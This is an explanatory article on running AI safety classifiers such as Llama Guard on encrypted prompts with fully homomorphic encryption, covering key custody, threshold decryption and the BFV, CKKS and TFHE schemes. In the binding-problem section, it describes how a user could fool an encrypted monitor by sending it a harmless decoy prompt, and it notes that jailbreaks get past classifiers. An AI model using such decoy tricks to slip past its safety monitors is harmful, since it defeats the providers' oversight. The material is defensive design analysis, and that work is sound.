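# Running safety classifiers on encrypted prompts with homomorphic encryption

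## Safety classifiers, encryption and the idea of a monitor that cannot read

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. The computer runs a program on encrypted inputs and produces an encrypted result, which only the holder of a secret key can open. Cryptographers proposed the idea in 1978 and found the first working construction in 2009. Researchers now use it to run neural networks, including large language models of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

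Companies that offer such models usually screen what people type with a safety classifier, also called a guardrail, which is a model that scores a prompt (the user's message) or a response as acceptable or harmful. The company's computers ordinarily process the user's words in readable form to do this. With FHE, a company could in principle run the same classifier on prompts that stay encrypted from the moment they leave the user's device, so that neither its staff nor an intruder on its servers could read them.

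### How a classifier handles a prompt

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a typical safety classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) started from a general language model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Its input is a single block of text containing a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the codes of any violated categories. In one illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier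 labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, under criminal planning.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the probability that the classifier's first token is "unsafe" can serve as a score. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold for that score. A strict threshold catches more harmful prompts but also stops more harmless ones. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for guardrails using a score *p* and a threshold *δ*, where high scores mean harmless. If *p* > *δ*, the request goes through, and otherwise the user gets a refusal.

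Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, describe how the internet company Cloudflare uses a later version, Llama Guard 3, on live traffic. The classifier sits in front of a customer's language model and checks each prompt against 13 categories. The customer writes a rule to log or block flagged prompts. Cloudflare allows each analysis at most two seconds, after which the system uses the results of whatever checks have finished. An encrypted classifier meant to replace this one would have to work in the same place, so the time limit matters for it too.

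None of these classifiers is especially reliable. Inan and colleagues measured Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.945 on prompts from their own test set but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They also warn that its training text was mostly English and that a cleverly worded prompt may manipulate it. Encryption doesn't fix these problems, because a classifier running on encrypted prompts can at best give the same answers as it would on readable ones.

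### Why the text has to be readable, and who objects

Cryptographers call readable data *plaintext* and encrypted data *ciphertext*. A classifier splits a prompt into tokens, looks up a list of numbers for each token, and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. It normally needs plaintext because this arithmetic depends on patterns in the words, which ordinary encryption is designed to remove. Llama Guard would still produce a score from ciphertext, but the score would not reflect the prompt's meaning.

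Most online services already encrypt their users' data at two stages. Encryption in transit protects a prompt on its way from the device to the server, and encryption at rest protects the copy on the server's disk. But to process the prompt, the server decrypts it into memory, where a dishonest administrator or a hacker may be able to copy it. FHE keeps the prompt encrypted during processing too.

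Some people have good reason to care about that stage. A programmer may paste in unreleased source code. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who wants a summary of a patient's history without revealing that history to the model's provider. Legal advice is another case. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Claude. Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that a Texas court took the opposite view of a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute. FHE would not by itself have kept Heppner's notes from the court, since the order went to the person who would have held the key, but it can keep the provider from holding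 a second readable copy.

Providers have their own reasons for wanting to read prompts. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts to its strongest models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days because some misuse only shows up across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic said in a risk report that it expected the retention rule to be unpopular with customers but thought it essential.

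OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a different approach, in which customers control the stored text, or the keys to it, while automated software looks for patterns across conversations. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic is now introducing a similar system that keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that large banks had pressed Anthropic on who holds the keys, what automated review can see and when a human may look. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk from OpenAI's side, Tetali argues more generally that encryption and related tools can support strong guardrails without routine human access to prompts.

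These arrangements limit which people see the text and where copies are stored, but automated systems still examine the content. Anthropic's real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, including traffic from customers it temporarily exempts from retention. FHE would also hide the text from the classifier, which would process only ciphertexts.

A user who wants no one to read their messages can instead give the provider no key at all, but this makes harmful content harder to detect. Kun (2026) notes in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* that services with end-to-end encryption, where only the people communicating can decrypt messages, cannot offer spam or virus detection because the provider cannot inspect the content. Min and colleagues find the same problem in encrypted chatbots. The encryption that protects an honest user also hides a jailbreak, a prompt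 written to get around a model's safety training, and the provider may never find out that it worked.

### How anyone can compute on a ciphertext

A server can compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978), in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, pointed out that RSA, then a new encryption method, allows one operation on encrypted numbers, multiplication. In an example with small values, encrypting a number means raising it to the third power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31 (64 minus 33). A server that has only the 8 and the 31 multiplies them, gets 248, and keeps the remainder, 17. The key holder decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and again taking the remainder, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4.

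Plain RSA is unsuitable for a monitor because it supports multiplication on encrypted numbers but not addition. It also always turns the same number into the same ciphertext, so a server could encrypt a guess and check whether it matches. Modern schemes add fresh randomness to each encryption, so two ciphertexts of the same prompt look unrelated, and an observer cannot tell which of two known messages a ciphertext contains.

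The word "fully" refers to the range of possible computations. Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, explains why addition, subtraction and multiplication are enough. If *x* and *y* are bits, each 0 or 1, then "*x* and *y*" is *xy*, "not *x*" is 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" is 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). Programmers can break any computation of fixed size into such steps. Ordinary encryption has three procedures, for making keys, encrypting and decrypting. A homomorphic scheme has a fourth, Evaluate, which takes a function *f* and ciphertexts of the messages *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ and produces a new ciphertext, with the guarantee that

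Decrypt(Evaluate(*f*, Encrypt(*m*₁), …, Encrypt(*m*ₜ))) = *f*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₜ).

Gentry also requires that the encrypted result be no larger, and no slower to decrypt, than a fresh ciphertext. Without this condition, a server could "evaluate" a classifier by sending it back with the encrypted prompt and leaving the user to decrypt the prompt and run the classifier.

Gentry compares fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to a locked glovebox in which a jeweller keeps gold and diamonds. Workers can use the gloves to assemble a ring, but they cannot take anything out because only the jeweller has the key. Gentry admits that the analogy fails in one respect, because the workers can see what is in the box, whereas FHE hides the data from the server that processes it.

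A computation on encrypted data cannot skip the parts that turn out not to matter, because skipping them would reveal that they did not matter. An encrypted classifier therefore has to run the whole calculation every time, even for an obviously harmless prompt that a classifier working on unencrypted text could pass after a brief check.

### The four steps

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for an encrypted language model. The version below replaces the language model with a safety classifier.

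1. **The user encrypts.** The user's device creates a *secret key*, which decrypts and which never leaves the device, and a set of *evaluation keys*. The evaluation keys are public material that the server needs in order to multiply ciphertexts and rearrange the values inside them. They do not let it decrypt anything. The device cuts the prompt into tokens, turns the tokens into numbers, encrypts the numbers, and sends the ciphertexts along with the evaluation keys.
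2. **The server computes.** It has the classifier's weights in plaintext and applies them to the ciphertexts. Every intermediate value that depends on the prompt is itself a ciphertext.
3. **The server returns a ciphertext.** This contains the *verdict*, meaning the classifier's output, whether a score or a yes/no decision.
4. **The key holder decrypts** and reads the verdict.

In FHE, the user's device does nothing between the first step and the last, whereas some other methods require two parties to exchange messages throughout the calculation.

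The usual security claim assumes a *semi-honest* (or honest-but-curious) server, whose operator runs the agreed program correctly but studies everything that passes through the machine to try to learn about the prompt. Fan and colleagues treat the prompt's length and the running time as public, so the operator learns both. The claim does not cover an operator who secretly runs a different program.

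Adding a fifth step in which the server learns the verdict could expose the encrypted data, for a reason Rivest and colleagues described in 1978. If a server can compare an encrypted number with constants of its own choosing and see the results, it can test whether the number is above 500,000, then above 250,000 or 750,000, and so on, halving the range each time. Twenty comparisons are enough to identify any whole number below a million. They concluded that a secure scheme could not, in general, offer comparisons at all. FHE avoids this problem by keeping the result of each comparison encrypted. But a safety classifier ends by comparing a score with a threshold, and a monitor is supposed to learn the result.

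### From a loan company to encrypted language models

The 1978 proposal started from a small loan company that kept its records on a rented computer. Encryption would hide the records from the computer's programmers, but the company could then only store and retrieve them, not use the computer to calculate its average loan. Rivest and colleagues suggested special encryption functions, "privacy homomorphisms", and offered examples that Rivest conceded were open to attack. Nobody had a secure scheme for arbitrary computations until Gentry published one in 2009. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) used a neural network to classify encrypted images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, at about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC, without revealing the images or the answers to the cloud service. By 2026 the technique had reached Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion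 parameters. *Cachemir* (2026) generated text with the model under encryption, at more than a minute and a half per token. *MOAI* (2026) found that encryption had a negligible effect on the model's accuracy on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Fan and colleagues ran all of the model's layers under encryption on a single graphics processor and published their code. The most important step for monitoring came from Min and colleagues, who ran Llama Guard itself on encrypted prompts.

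That is a long way from the loan company, though Lim and colleagues still describe existing systems for private language models as "far from practical deployment". Kun is more hopeful and argues that FHE turns the choice between privacy and useful services into a question of cost. A safety monitor faces other problems besides cost. In the four steps above, the user holds the secret key, so only the user can read the verdict, not the company running the check. Whether anyone else could hold the key without also being able to read the prompt depends as much on institutions as on mathematics. If the company cannot read the verdict, it is unclear whether it could use it to refuse a dangerous request or to prove to an auditor that it checked.

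## Who holds the key and who learns the verdict

*FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), a blog post on testing AI models under encryption, includes a checklist for designers. Two of its questions are "Who decrypts?" and "Who needs the computed results?" For most uses of FHE, the answer to both is the user, but with a safety monitor, the company needs the result.

Computing on a ciphertext produces another ciphertext under the same key, so a key that decrypts the verdict also decrypts the prompt. Converting the verdict to a different key doesn't help much. *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020), a survey, describes re-encryption keys, which let a server turn a ciphertext under Alice's key into one under Bob's. If the company had a re-encryption key from the user's key to its own, it could convert and read the verdict, but it could do the same with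 the prompt.

There are five main ways to arrange the keys:

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt | Who can read the verdict | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user holds the key and the AI model also runs under encryption | The user | The user, by seeing whether a refusal comes back | The server's program, without anyone at the company learning the verdict |
| The user holds the key but the model needs plaintext | The user and the model's provider | The user | The user, or the provider if the user passes the verdict on |
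| A company holds the key and a vendor monitors its staff's prompts | The employee and the company | The company | The company |
| Several parties hold shares of the key | The user, and enough share holders acting together | Whoever the share holders open it for | That recipient |
| The user decrypts the verdict and reports it | The user | The user, and the company if the report is true | The company |

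In the last three rows, the model's provider can read the prompt too if the model works on plaintext.

### When the user holds the key

Min and colleagues run both the chatbot and the safety classifier on ciphertexts, and only the user has the secret key, so nobody at the company sees the prompt, the answer or the verdict. The server can still block an answer, because the encrypted verdict is a 0 or 1 that selects between the model's answer and a refusal. But the company can't do anything that depends on knowing the verdict, such as suspend a repeat offender, alert a human reviewer, or notice the pattern across many requests that Anthropic's retention rule is meant to catch.

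The user's device also has to create the key. If the operator creates it and sends it to the user's browser, which is convenient for a demonstration, the operator can keep a copy and read everything.

If the model needs plaintext, the user has to send its provider a readable prompt, so FHE can hide the prompt only from a separate monitor. An individual's draft posted through the internet standards body IETF (2026) describes a similar setup, in which an AI application encrypts its input for an outside tool that runs a model on ciphertexts. Encrypted monitoring could suit someone who wants a second company to check their prompts without seeing the text. It does little for the model's provider, which can run its own classifier on the readable prompt with far less computation. The provider could instead encrypt the prompt under its own key, send it to the monitor and read the verdict itself,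 which would be ordinary outsourcing.

### When a company holds the key

Suppose a bank wants to check what its employees type into a chatbot, and a security vendor has a better classifier than the bank could build. The bank's gateway encrypts each prompt and sends it to the vendor, which runs the classifier and returns an encrypted verdict. The bank decrypts the verdict and either forwards the prompt or blocks it. The vendor never sees the text, which the bank could already read at its own gateway.

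The bank could avoid encryption by running the vendor's classifier on its own machines, but Kun points out that handing over a proprietary model risks leaking it. FHE lets the vendor run the model itself without seeing the bank's prompts. Kun describes a comparable Google demonstration that runs Kitsune, a system for detecting unusual network traffic, under encryption, so that a service provider can use it without seeing the contents of the traffic.

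Of the five arrangements, this one fits FHE most naturally, because the organisation that holds the key also needs the verdict. But it gives employees no privacy from their employer, and it concentrates the risk, because a thief who stole the bank's key could read every ciphertext the vendor had stored. *Practical Zero-Knowledge PIOP for Public Key and Ciphertext Generation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues) describes the owner of a single key as a single point of failure.

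### Splitting the key among several parties

Threshold decryption divides the secret key into shares so that no single party has the whole key. Users encrypt prompts under a joint public key, and the server runs the classifier on the encrypted prompts as usual. The parties holding the shares then work together to decrypt the verdict and refuse to decrypt anything else.

This toy example uses numbers far too small to be secure. All arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 1,161 becomes 161. The secret key *s* is 7.

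1. Three parties hold the shares 412, 305 and 290, which add up to 1,007 and so wrap around to 7. In a real system the parties create their shares together, and nobody ever computes the total.
2. The encrypted verdict is a pair of numbers, *a* and *b*, with *b* = *as* + *e* + 100*m*. Here *m* is the verdict (1 for "safe") and *e* is a small random error that the encryption needs for security. If *a* is 23 and *e* is 2, then *b* is 161 + 2 + 100 = 263.
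3. Each party multiplies *a* by its share and adds some random noise. The first gets 476, adds 15 and sends 491. The others get 15 and 670, add −21 and 9, and send 994 and 679. These three numbers are called partial decryptions.
4. Whoever is to read the verdict adds them up, which gives 164 after wrapping around, and subtracts the total from *b*. The result is 99. The nearest multiple of 100 is 100, so the verdict is 1.

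*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) gives the general formula for two widely used schemes, BFV and CKKS. It writes a ciphertext as (*c*₀, *c*₁), with the opposite sign convention from the example. The party with share *skᵢ* sends *hᵢ* = *skᵢ* · *c*₁ + *eᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is its noise, and the sum is

*c*₀ + Σ*hᵢ* = Δ*m* + *e*(ct) + Σ*eᵢ*.

Δ is a scaling factor (100 in the example) and *e*(ct) is the error already in the ciphertext. BFV rounds both kinds of error away, while CKKS divides by Δ and leaves a slight inaccuracy in the answer.

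The noise in step 3 protects the key. Without it, the subtraction in step 4 would give exactly 102, and anyone who saw this could work out that 23*s* = 263 − 102 = 161, so *s* = 7. Real keys contain hundreds of unknown numbers, but Smart (2026), in *TFHE (FHE), ZHEnith (ZK) and Nexus (MPC)*, warns that a few unprotected decryptions would still reveal the key. The noise also hides each party's own share, as *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) explains. The noise must be much larger than the ciphertext's existing error, so the scheme needs extra room for it. In an alternative Smart describes, the parties also round jointly and reveal only *m*, but this takes several rounds of messages.

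Some systems split the decryption key into shares and need every share to decrypt a result. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites fitted a survival model to lymphoma data and jointly decrypted only the combined totals. The model's coefficients matched those from an unencrypted calculation to within about two trillionths. But any one site can prevent decryption by refusing to take part or losing its share.

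Other systems need only some of the shares. The documentation for Zama's *KMS*, a key management service for encrypted blockchain applications, describes 13 operators and gives 9 as an example of how many must take part to decrypt a value. Zama reports that creating the key took about 55 hours in November 2025 and that each operator sent 10.5 terabytes of data. Decrypting a result is much quicker. Smart gives a rate of about 25 encrypted 64-bit numbers per second in production, after a preparatory step of 850 milliseconds for each number. Each of these numbers takes 32 ciphertexts, while a yes/no verdict could fit in one. Joint decryption would therefore add little to the time an encrypted classifier already needs.

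A harder problem is making sure that the share holders open only verdicts. The prompt is also encrypted under the joint key, so the same four steps would open it. Before a public decryption, Zama's system checks that the requester has permission to open that ciphertext, and it keeps a record of the operation. A safety monitor would need a rule that only the output of the agreed classifier may be opened, and the share holders would need a way to check that a ciphertext is that output. They could repeat the whole encrypted computation and compare the results, but this works only if the computation gives the same ciphertext every time. Smart notes that a strong definition of security requires randomness in the computation, though TFHE, the scheme Zama uses, can provide both repeatable results and this level of security under an idealised assumption about hash functions.

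The share holders could also conspire. *Tulva* (2026), a design for threshold FHE, assumes an attacker who controls some of the parties and also obtains a few partial decryptions from honest ones. The prompt stays secret as long as the controlled parties and the honest partial decryptions together number fewer than the threshold. Zama's protocol tolerates up to 4 dishonest operators out of 13. The company argues that the other operators would detect misbehaviour and that the offender's business would suffer. That argument is weaker for secret collusion, since operators who pooled their shares privately could decrypt a prompt without using the official system. Zama's main defence against this is to run each operator's software in a hardware-isolated area that even the operator can't read.

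Whether users should trust a split key therefore depends mostly on who holds the shares. They would get little protection if an AI company gave all the shares to its own departments, and more if it split them with a regulator, an auditor and a civil liberties group. *FHE for Open Model Audits* proposes a similar division for testing models, in which the developer and the evaluator jointly decrypt only a model's accuracy score. The paper concedes that the scheme isn't feasible, partly because every model would need a new key.

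The holders of the key shares also decide who learns the verdict. As *Computing Blindfolded* warns, anyone who collects enough partial decryptions can complete the decryption, so the parties have to protect them on the way to the intended reader. Zama can re-encrypt a result so that only one chosen user can open it. A monitor could use the same method to send verdicts only to a company's safety team.

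Multi-key encryption gives the user more control. Hwang and colleagues explain that each party creates its own key pair, and the server can still compute on ciphertexts made under different keys. Decrypting the result requires a partial decryption from everyone whose data went into it. If a prompt were encrypted under the user's key alone, nobody else could read it, and the company could read the verdict only with the user's help. If the user refused, the company could refuse to answer the prompt. A dishonest user could also change the verdict by sending a false partial decryption.

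### Asking the user to report the verdict

The user can also decrypt the verdict and report it to the company. In *Proteus*, Folkerts and Tsoutsos consider this for a service that checks encrypted chat messages and see two problems.

A user who decrypts the verdict and reports it to the server can lie about it. Folkerts and Tsoutsos suggest that the server mask and sign the verdict before sending it, all under encryption. To mask it, the server flips the bit or leaves it alone according to a secret coin toss, so the user doesn't know which verdict they are passing on. A user who knows their prompt is harmful could still flip the masked bit, which would flip the verdict whatever the coin toss was. The signature is meant to prevent this. For example, the server could pick two long random codes, one for "safe" and one for "harmful", and have the encrypted computation return only the matching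 one. The user could pass on that code but would have almost no chance of guessing the other.

Folkerts and Tsoutsos consider a dishonest server the bigger problem. It could send the user a different ciphertext to decrypt, such as part of an encryption key, and learn the contents from the reply. Masking makes this harder to notice, since the user sees a random-looking value either way. They also argue that the server shouldn't learn the verdict, because its operator could use verdicts to infer other private information. Reporting is therefore reasonable only if the user trusts the company to follow the protocol.

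### The binding problem

FHE does not guarantee that the monitor and the model receive the same prompt. This is the binding problem, and it can arise whenever the user prepares a separate copy for the monitor. For example, a user could ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent but send the monitor an encrypted request for a cake recipe, and the monitor would correctly return "safe". Comparing the two ciphertexts wouldn't expose the switch, since even identical prompts look unrelated once encrypted. The bank in the earlier example avoids this problem because its gateway makes the copy, not the employee.

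Before chatbots, the same problem arose with web traffic. *BlindBox* (Sherry, Lan and colleagues, 2015) describes a system for inspecting encrypted traffic without decrypting all of it. The sender encrypts the traffic in the ordinary way and also sends separately encrypted words for the monitor to search. The receiver decrypts the real traffic and checks that the words match it, according to a 2016 blog summary also titled *BlindBox*. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) notes that if both sender and receiver are dishonest, they can feed the monitor fake data. It also reports that the system uses 500% extra bandwidth and takes 97 seconds to set up a connection with 3,000 search rules.

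A chatbot's provider can do the receiver's job if it reads the prompt anyway. The user tells the provider which random numbers went into the monitor's ciphertext. The provider then encrypts the prompt with the same numbers and checks that the ciphertexts match. *Inference Control for Privacy-Preserving Genome Matching* (2014) also reveals the randomness to prove what a ciphertext contains. The check requires little more than one extra encryption, but the monitor has to trust the provider.

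If the model runs under encryption, the server can use one ciphertext for both the model and the classifier. Two of the three classifiers that Min and colleagues tested, JBShield and GradSafe, work this way automatically, because they examine the model's encrypted internal state as it processes the prompt. But on average JBShield let through 77% of attacks and GradSafe 62%, compared with 39% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard needs its own encrypted copy of the prompt with its own instructions, and Min and colleagues assume that the user follows the encryption protocol correctly. Packing both copies into the same ciphertexts saves memory but halves the number of requests that fit, from 16 to 8. It doesn't solve the binding problem, because the copies still occupy separate places and could contain different text.

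The server could compare the two copies under encryption. *TraceSecure* (2020), a proposal for private contact tracing, subtracts one encrypted number from another and multiplies the difference by a random number, which gives an encrypted zero if the originals match. A chatbot's server could do something similar for each token and build the result into the gate, so that a mismatch leads to a refusal. This would add more encrypted comparisons to every request.

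One ciphertext can also serve both a chatbot that needs plaintext and a monitor that works on encrypted data. In *Proteus*, the user encrypts data once with ASCON, an ordinary cipher, and gives the server a copy of the ASCON key encrypted with FHE. In a process called transciphering, the server uses the encrypted key to turn the ASCON ciphertext into an FHE ciphertext of the same data, without seeing the data. A chatbot's provider could decrypt the ASCON ciphertext normally while a separate monitor transciphered it.

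A dishonest user could give the monitor the wrong key, so that the classifier would examine gibberish and find nothing harmful. Folkerts and Tsoutsos catch this by sampling 16 bits that are always zero in real text. The check takes 312 milliseconds, and random gibberish passes it only once in 65,536 tries. Transciphering, which removes the ASCON encryption, is much slower. It took 128.7 seconds for 512 bytes, about a paragraph of text, on a 24-core desktop computer.

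The remaining option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The user would prove that the monitor's ciphertext and the message to the chatbot contain the same prompt. Existing proofs for FHE mostly cover a simpler claim, that a ciphertext is properly formed and its contents fall within an allowed range. Bottazzi's *Greco* gives the example of an encrypted election in which valid votes are 0 or 1 and a dishonest voter submits 145,127,835. Smart reports that producing such a proof for a TFHE ciphertext takes 536 milliseconds on a laptop and checking it takes 45 milliseconds on a server. *Faster Short Pairing-Based NIZK Proofs for Ring LWE Ciphertexts* (Bernard, Elkazdadi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of the most computationally demanding operations about sevenfold compared with earlier proofs of this kind. A user could still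 pass all of these checks by properly encrypting a different text from the one sent to the chatbot.

The missing part is a proof about the message the chatbot receives. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) has users prove that their encrypted internet traffic complies with a network's rules. For some applications this takes tens of seconds, and users may have to store hundreds of megabytes of data. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues later built Zombie, which does most of the computation in the idle time between requests, and they describe the approach as on "the verge of practicality". A proof that the ordinary encrypted message and the FHE ciphertext contain the same prompt would have to cover both, so it would take more computation than a proof about either one alone. The chatbot's provider would also have to refuse any prompt that arrived without such a proof.

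## BFV, CKKS and TFHE: what each scheme can compute

The server has to run the classifier on ciphertexts no matter who holds the key, and what it can run depends on the encryption scheme. Researchers mostly choose among BFV, CKKS and TFHE. All three hide data in equations with small random errors, but they differ in how much data one ciphertext holds and which operations take little computation.

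### Learning with errors

The toy cipher from the split-key example shows the principle. Arithmetic again wraps around at *q* = 1,000 and the secret key is again *s* = 7, but the message is now *m* = 3. To encrypt it, the user's device picks a random number *a* = 123 and a small random error *e* = 4, multiplies the message by a scale of 100, and computes

*b* = *as* + 100*m* + *e* = 861 + 300 + 4 = 1,165,

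which wraps around to 165. The ciphertext is the pair (123, 165). To decrypt it, the key holder subtracts *as* from *b* and gets 165 − 861 = −696, which wraps around to 304. The nearest multiple of 100 is 300, so the message is 3.

The error protects the key, as the added noise did in that example. Anyone who knows that the message is 3 learns only that 123*s* is near 865. An attacker on a real system may see many such equations. School algebra would solve them if they were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method when each one is slightly wrong. Oded Regev introduced this problem, *learning with errors*, in 2005. Chillotti, Gama and colleagues note in *TFHE* that for large keys, an average case of the problem is as hard as the worst cases of certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

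The toy scheme is not secure. An attacker who knew the message could try all 1,000 possible keys and find that only 11 give an error between −5 and 5. A second known message would usually narrow these to one key. Real schemes replace the single numbers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a system for running language models under encryption, uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients for CKKS. Its TFHE ciphertexts are simpler, with 1,024 random numbers *a* and one *b*.

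Adding two ciphertexts adds their messages. Suppose a second ciphertext encrypts 2, with *a* = 456 and *e* = 2, which makes *b* = 394. The server adds the two pairs and gets (579, 559). The key holder computes 559 − 579 × 7 = −3,494, which wraps around to 506 and rounds to 5. The errors also add up, and decryption fails once their total reaches 50.

Multiplication takes more work. Someone with the key could multiply 304 by 202 to get 61,408, which is 6 at a scale of 10,000, and divide by 100 to return to the old scale. The server has to do this without knowing *s*. Multiplying out (*b*₁ − *a*₁*s*)(*b*₂ − *a*₂*s*) gives

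*b*₁*b*₂ − (*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁)*s* + *a*₁*a*₂*s*²,

so the product needs three numbers instead of two, the third belonging to *s*². Fan and Vercauteren, in *Somewhat Practical Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, get back to two with an evaluation key that contains *s*² in encrypted form, a step known as relinearisation. All this needs a much larger *q* than 1,000, so the toy can add but not multiply.

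BFV and CKKS can pack thousands of values into one ciphertext, each in its own position, called a slot. A TFHE ciphertext usually holds one small value.

| Scheme | What one ciphertext holds | Cheap operations | Awkward operations | Suitable monitoring tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFV | Thousands of exact whole numbers | Adding, multiplying and rotating slots | Comparisons, fractions, long computations | Matching against a list, counting keywords |
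| CKKS | Thousands of approximate real numbers | Adding, multiplying and rotating slots | Comparisons, division, exact answers | Comparing embeddings, running neural networks |
| TFHE | One bit or small whole number | Table lookups, comparisons, logic | Multiplying large numbers, processing long lists | Decision trees, thresholds, bit-level ciphers |

### BFV: exact whole numbers

The toy example is a miniature BFV ciphertext, with messages from 0 to 9 and a scale of 1,000 divided by 10. In general, BFV messages wrap around at a number *t*, and the scale is *q*/*t*, rounded down. Decryption rounds the error away, so the answer is exact as long as *t* is larger than any result the computation should produce.

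With a suitable prime *t*, one ciphertext has thousands of slots, and adding or multiplying two ciphertexts acts on every slot at once. The server can also rotate the slots, which it must do to combine values in different slots. To add up the slots (3, 1, 4, 2), it rotates them by two places to get (4, 2, 3, 1) and adds, which gives (7, 3, 7, 3). Rotating that by one place and adding again puts the total, 10, in every slot. Summing thousands of slots takes only a dozen or so of these rotate-and-add steps.

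A keyword counter needs little more than this. Suppose *t* is 7 and the user's device replaces each word with its number in a shared dictionary, so a four-word prompt becomes (3, 5, 3, 1). The server has to count how often word 3 appears.

1. It subtracts 3 from every slot, which gives (0, 2, 0, 5) after wrapping around at 7.
2. It raises every slot to the sixth power. By a theorem of Fermat's, any number other than 0 becomes 1 when the arithmetic wraps around at 7, so the result is (0, 1, 0, 1).
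3. It subtracts each slot from 1 to get (1, 0, 1, 0), with a 1 wherever the word matched.
4. It adds up the slots and gets an encrypted 2.

A realistic dictionary might use *t* = 65,537. The power in step 2 then becomes 65,536, which takes 16 successive squarings. To check a word against a whole list, the server can subtract each entry from it and multiply the differences. The product is zero only if an entry matches. For a list of 1,000 entries, multiplying in pairs takes ten rounds. The Romanian security company certSIGN lists private queries on encrypted genomes, which also search for known patterns, among BFV's applications. A keyword filter is a crude safety classifier because a user can get around it by misspelling a word.

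Finding the larger of two numbers is harder than checking whether they are equal. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a comparison of ten FHE methods, explains that BFV can find the larger number exactly by evaluating a long polynomial. The number of multiplications grows roughly with the square root of 2*ᵇ* for *b*-bit numbers, so 16-bit numbers need on the order of 256. Refreshing a BFV ciphertext whose error has grown too large takes from several seconds to several hours, and most BFV software doesn't offer it. BFV therefore suits short computations whose length the designer knows in advance.

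### CKKS: approximate real numbers

Neural networks calculate with fractions, which BFV handles badly. A programmer can store 1.5 as 1,500 with a scale of 1,000, but every multiplication also multiplies the scales. The number of digits doubles with each squaring, so ten squarings in a row increase it about a thousandfold. *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, by Cheon, Kim and colleagues, introduced the scheme now called CKKS to avoid this growth.

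CKKS gives up exactness. BFV keeps the message and the error apart so that decryption can remove the error, whereas CKKS lets the error change the last digits of the message and treats it like the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. If 1.5 and 2.25 are encoded at a scale of 1,000, as 1,500 and 2,250, their ciphertexts might decrypt to 1,502 and 2,249. The product is 3,377,998 at a scale of 1,000,000. The server then *rescales*, dividing the encrypted value and the modulus *q* by 1,000. This leaves 3,378 at the original scale, which represents 3.378, while the exact answer is 3.375.

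Rescaling drops digits that were mostly error. With rescaling, the modulus a computation needs grows in proportion to the number of consecutive multiplications, not exponentially. Cheon and colleagues prove that the encrypted computation loses at most one more bit of precision than unencrypted arithmetic. If 16 encrypted numbers each have 20 bits of precision, their product has 15, compared with 16 for an unencrypted calculation. But each rescaling uses up part of the modulus *q*, so a ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it.

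CKKS packs half as many values as its polynomials have coefficients, so the 65,536 coefficients in ROSETTA provide 32,768 slots. Each slot holds a complex number, and some systems store a second real number in the imaginary part. The operations that take little compute are the same as in BFV.

Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, are well suited to a ciphertext's slots. A server can measure how similar two embeddings are by multiplying them slot by slot and adding up the results. If an embedding has 4,096 numbers, eight copies of it fit in 32,768 slots. A monitor could therefore compare an encrypted prompt with eight known jailbreaks using a single multiplication, followed by rotations and additions. A neural network's layers consist largely of similar sums of products.

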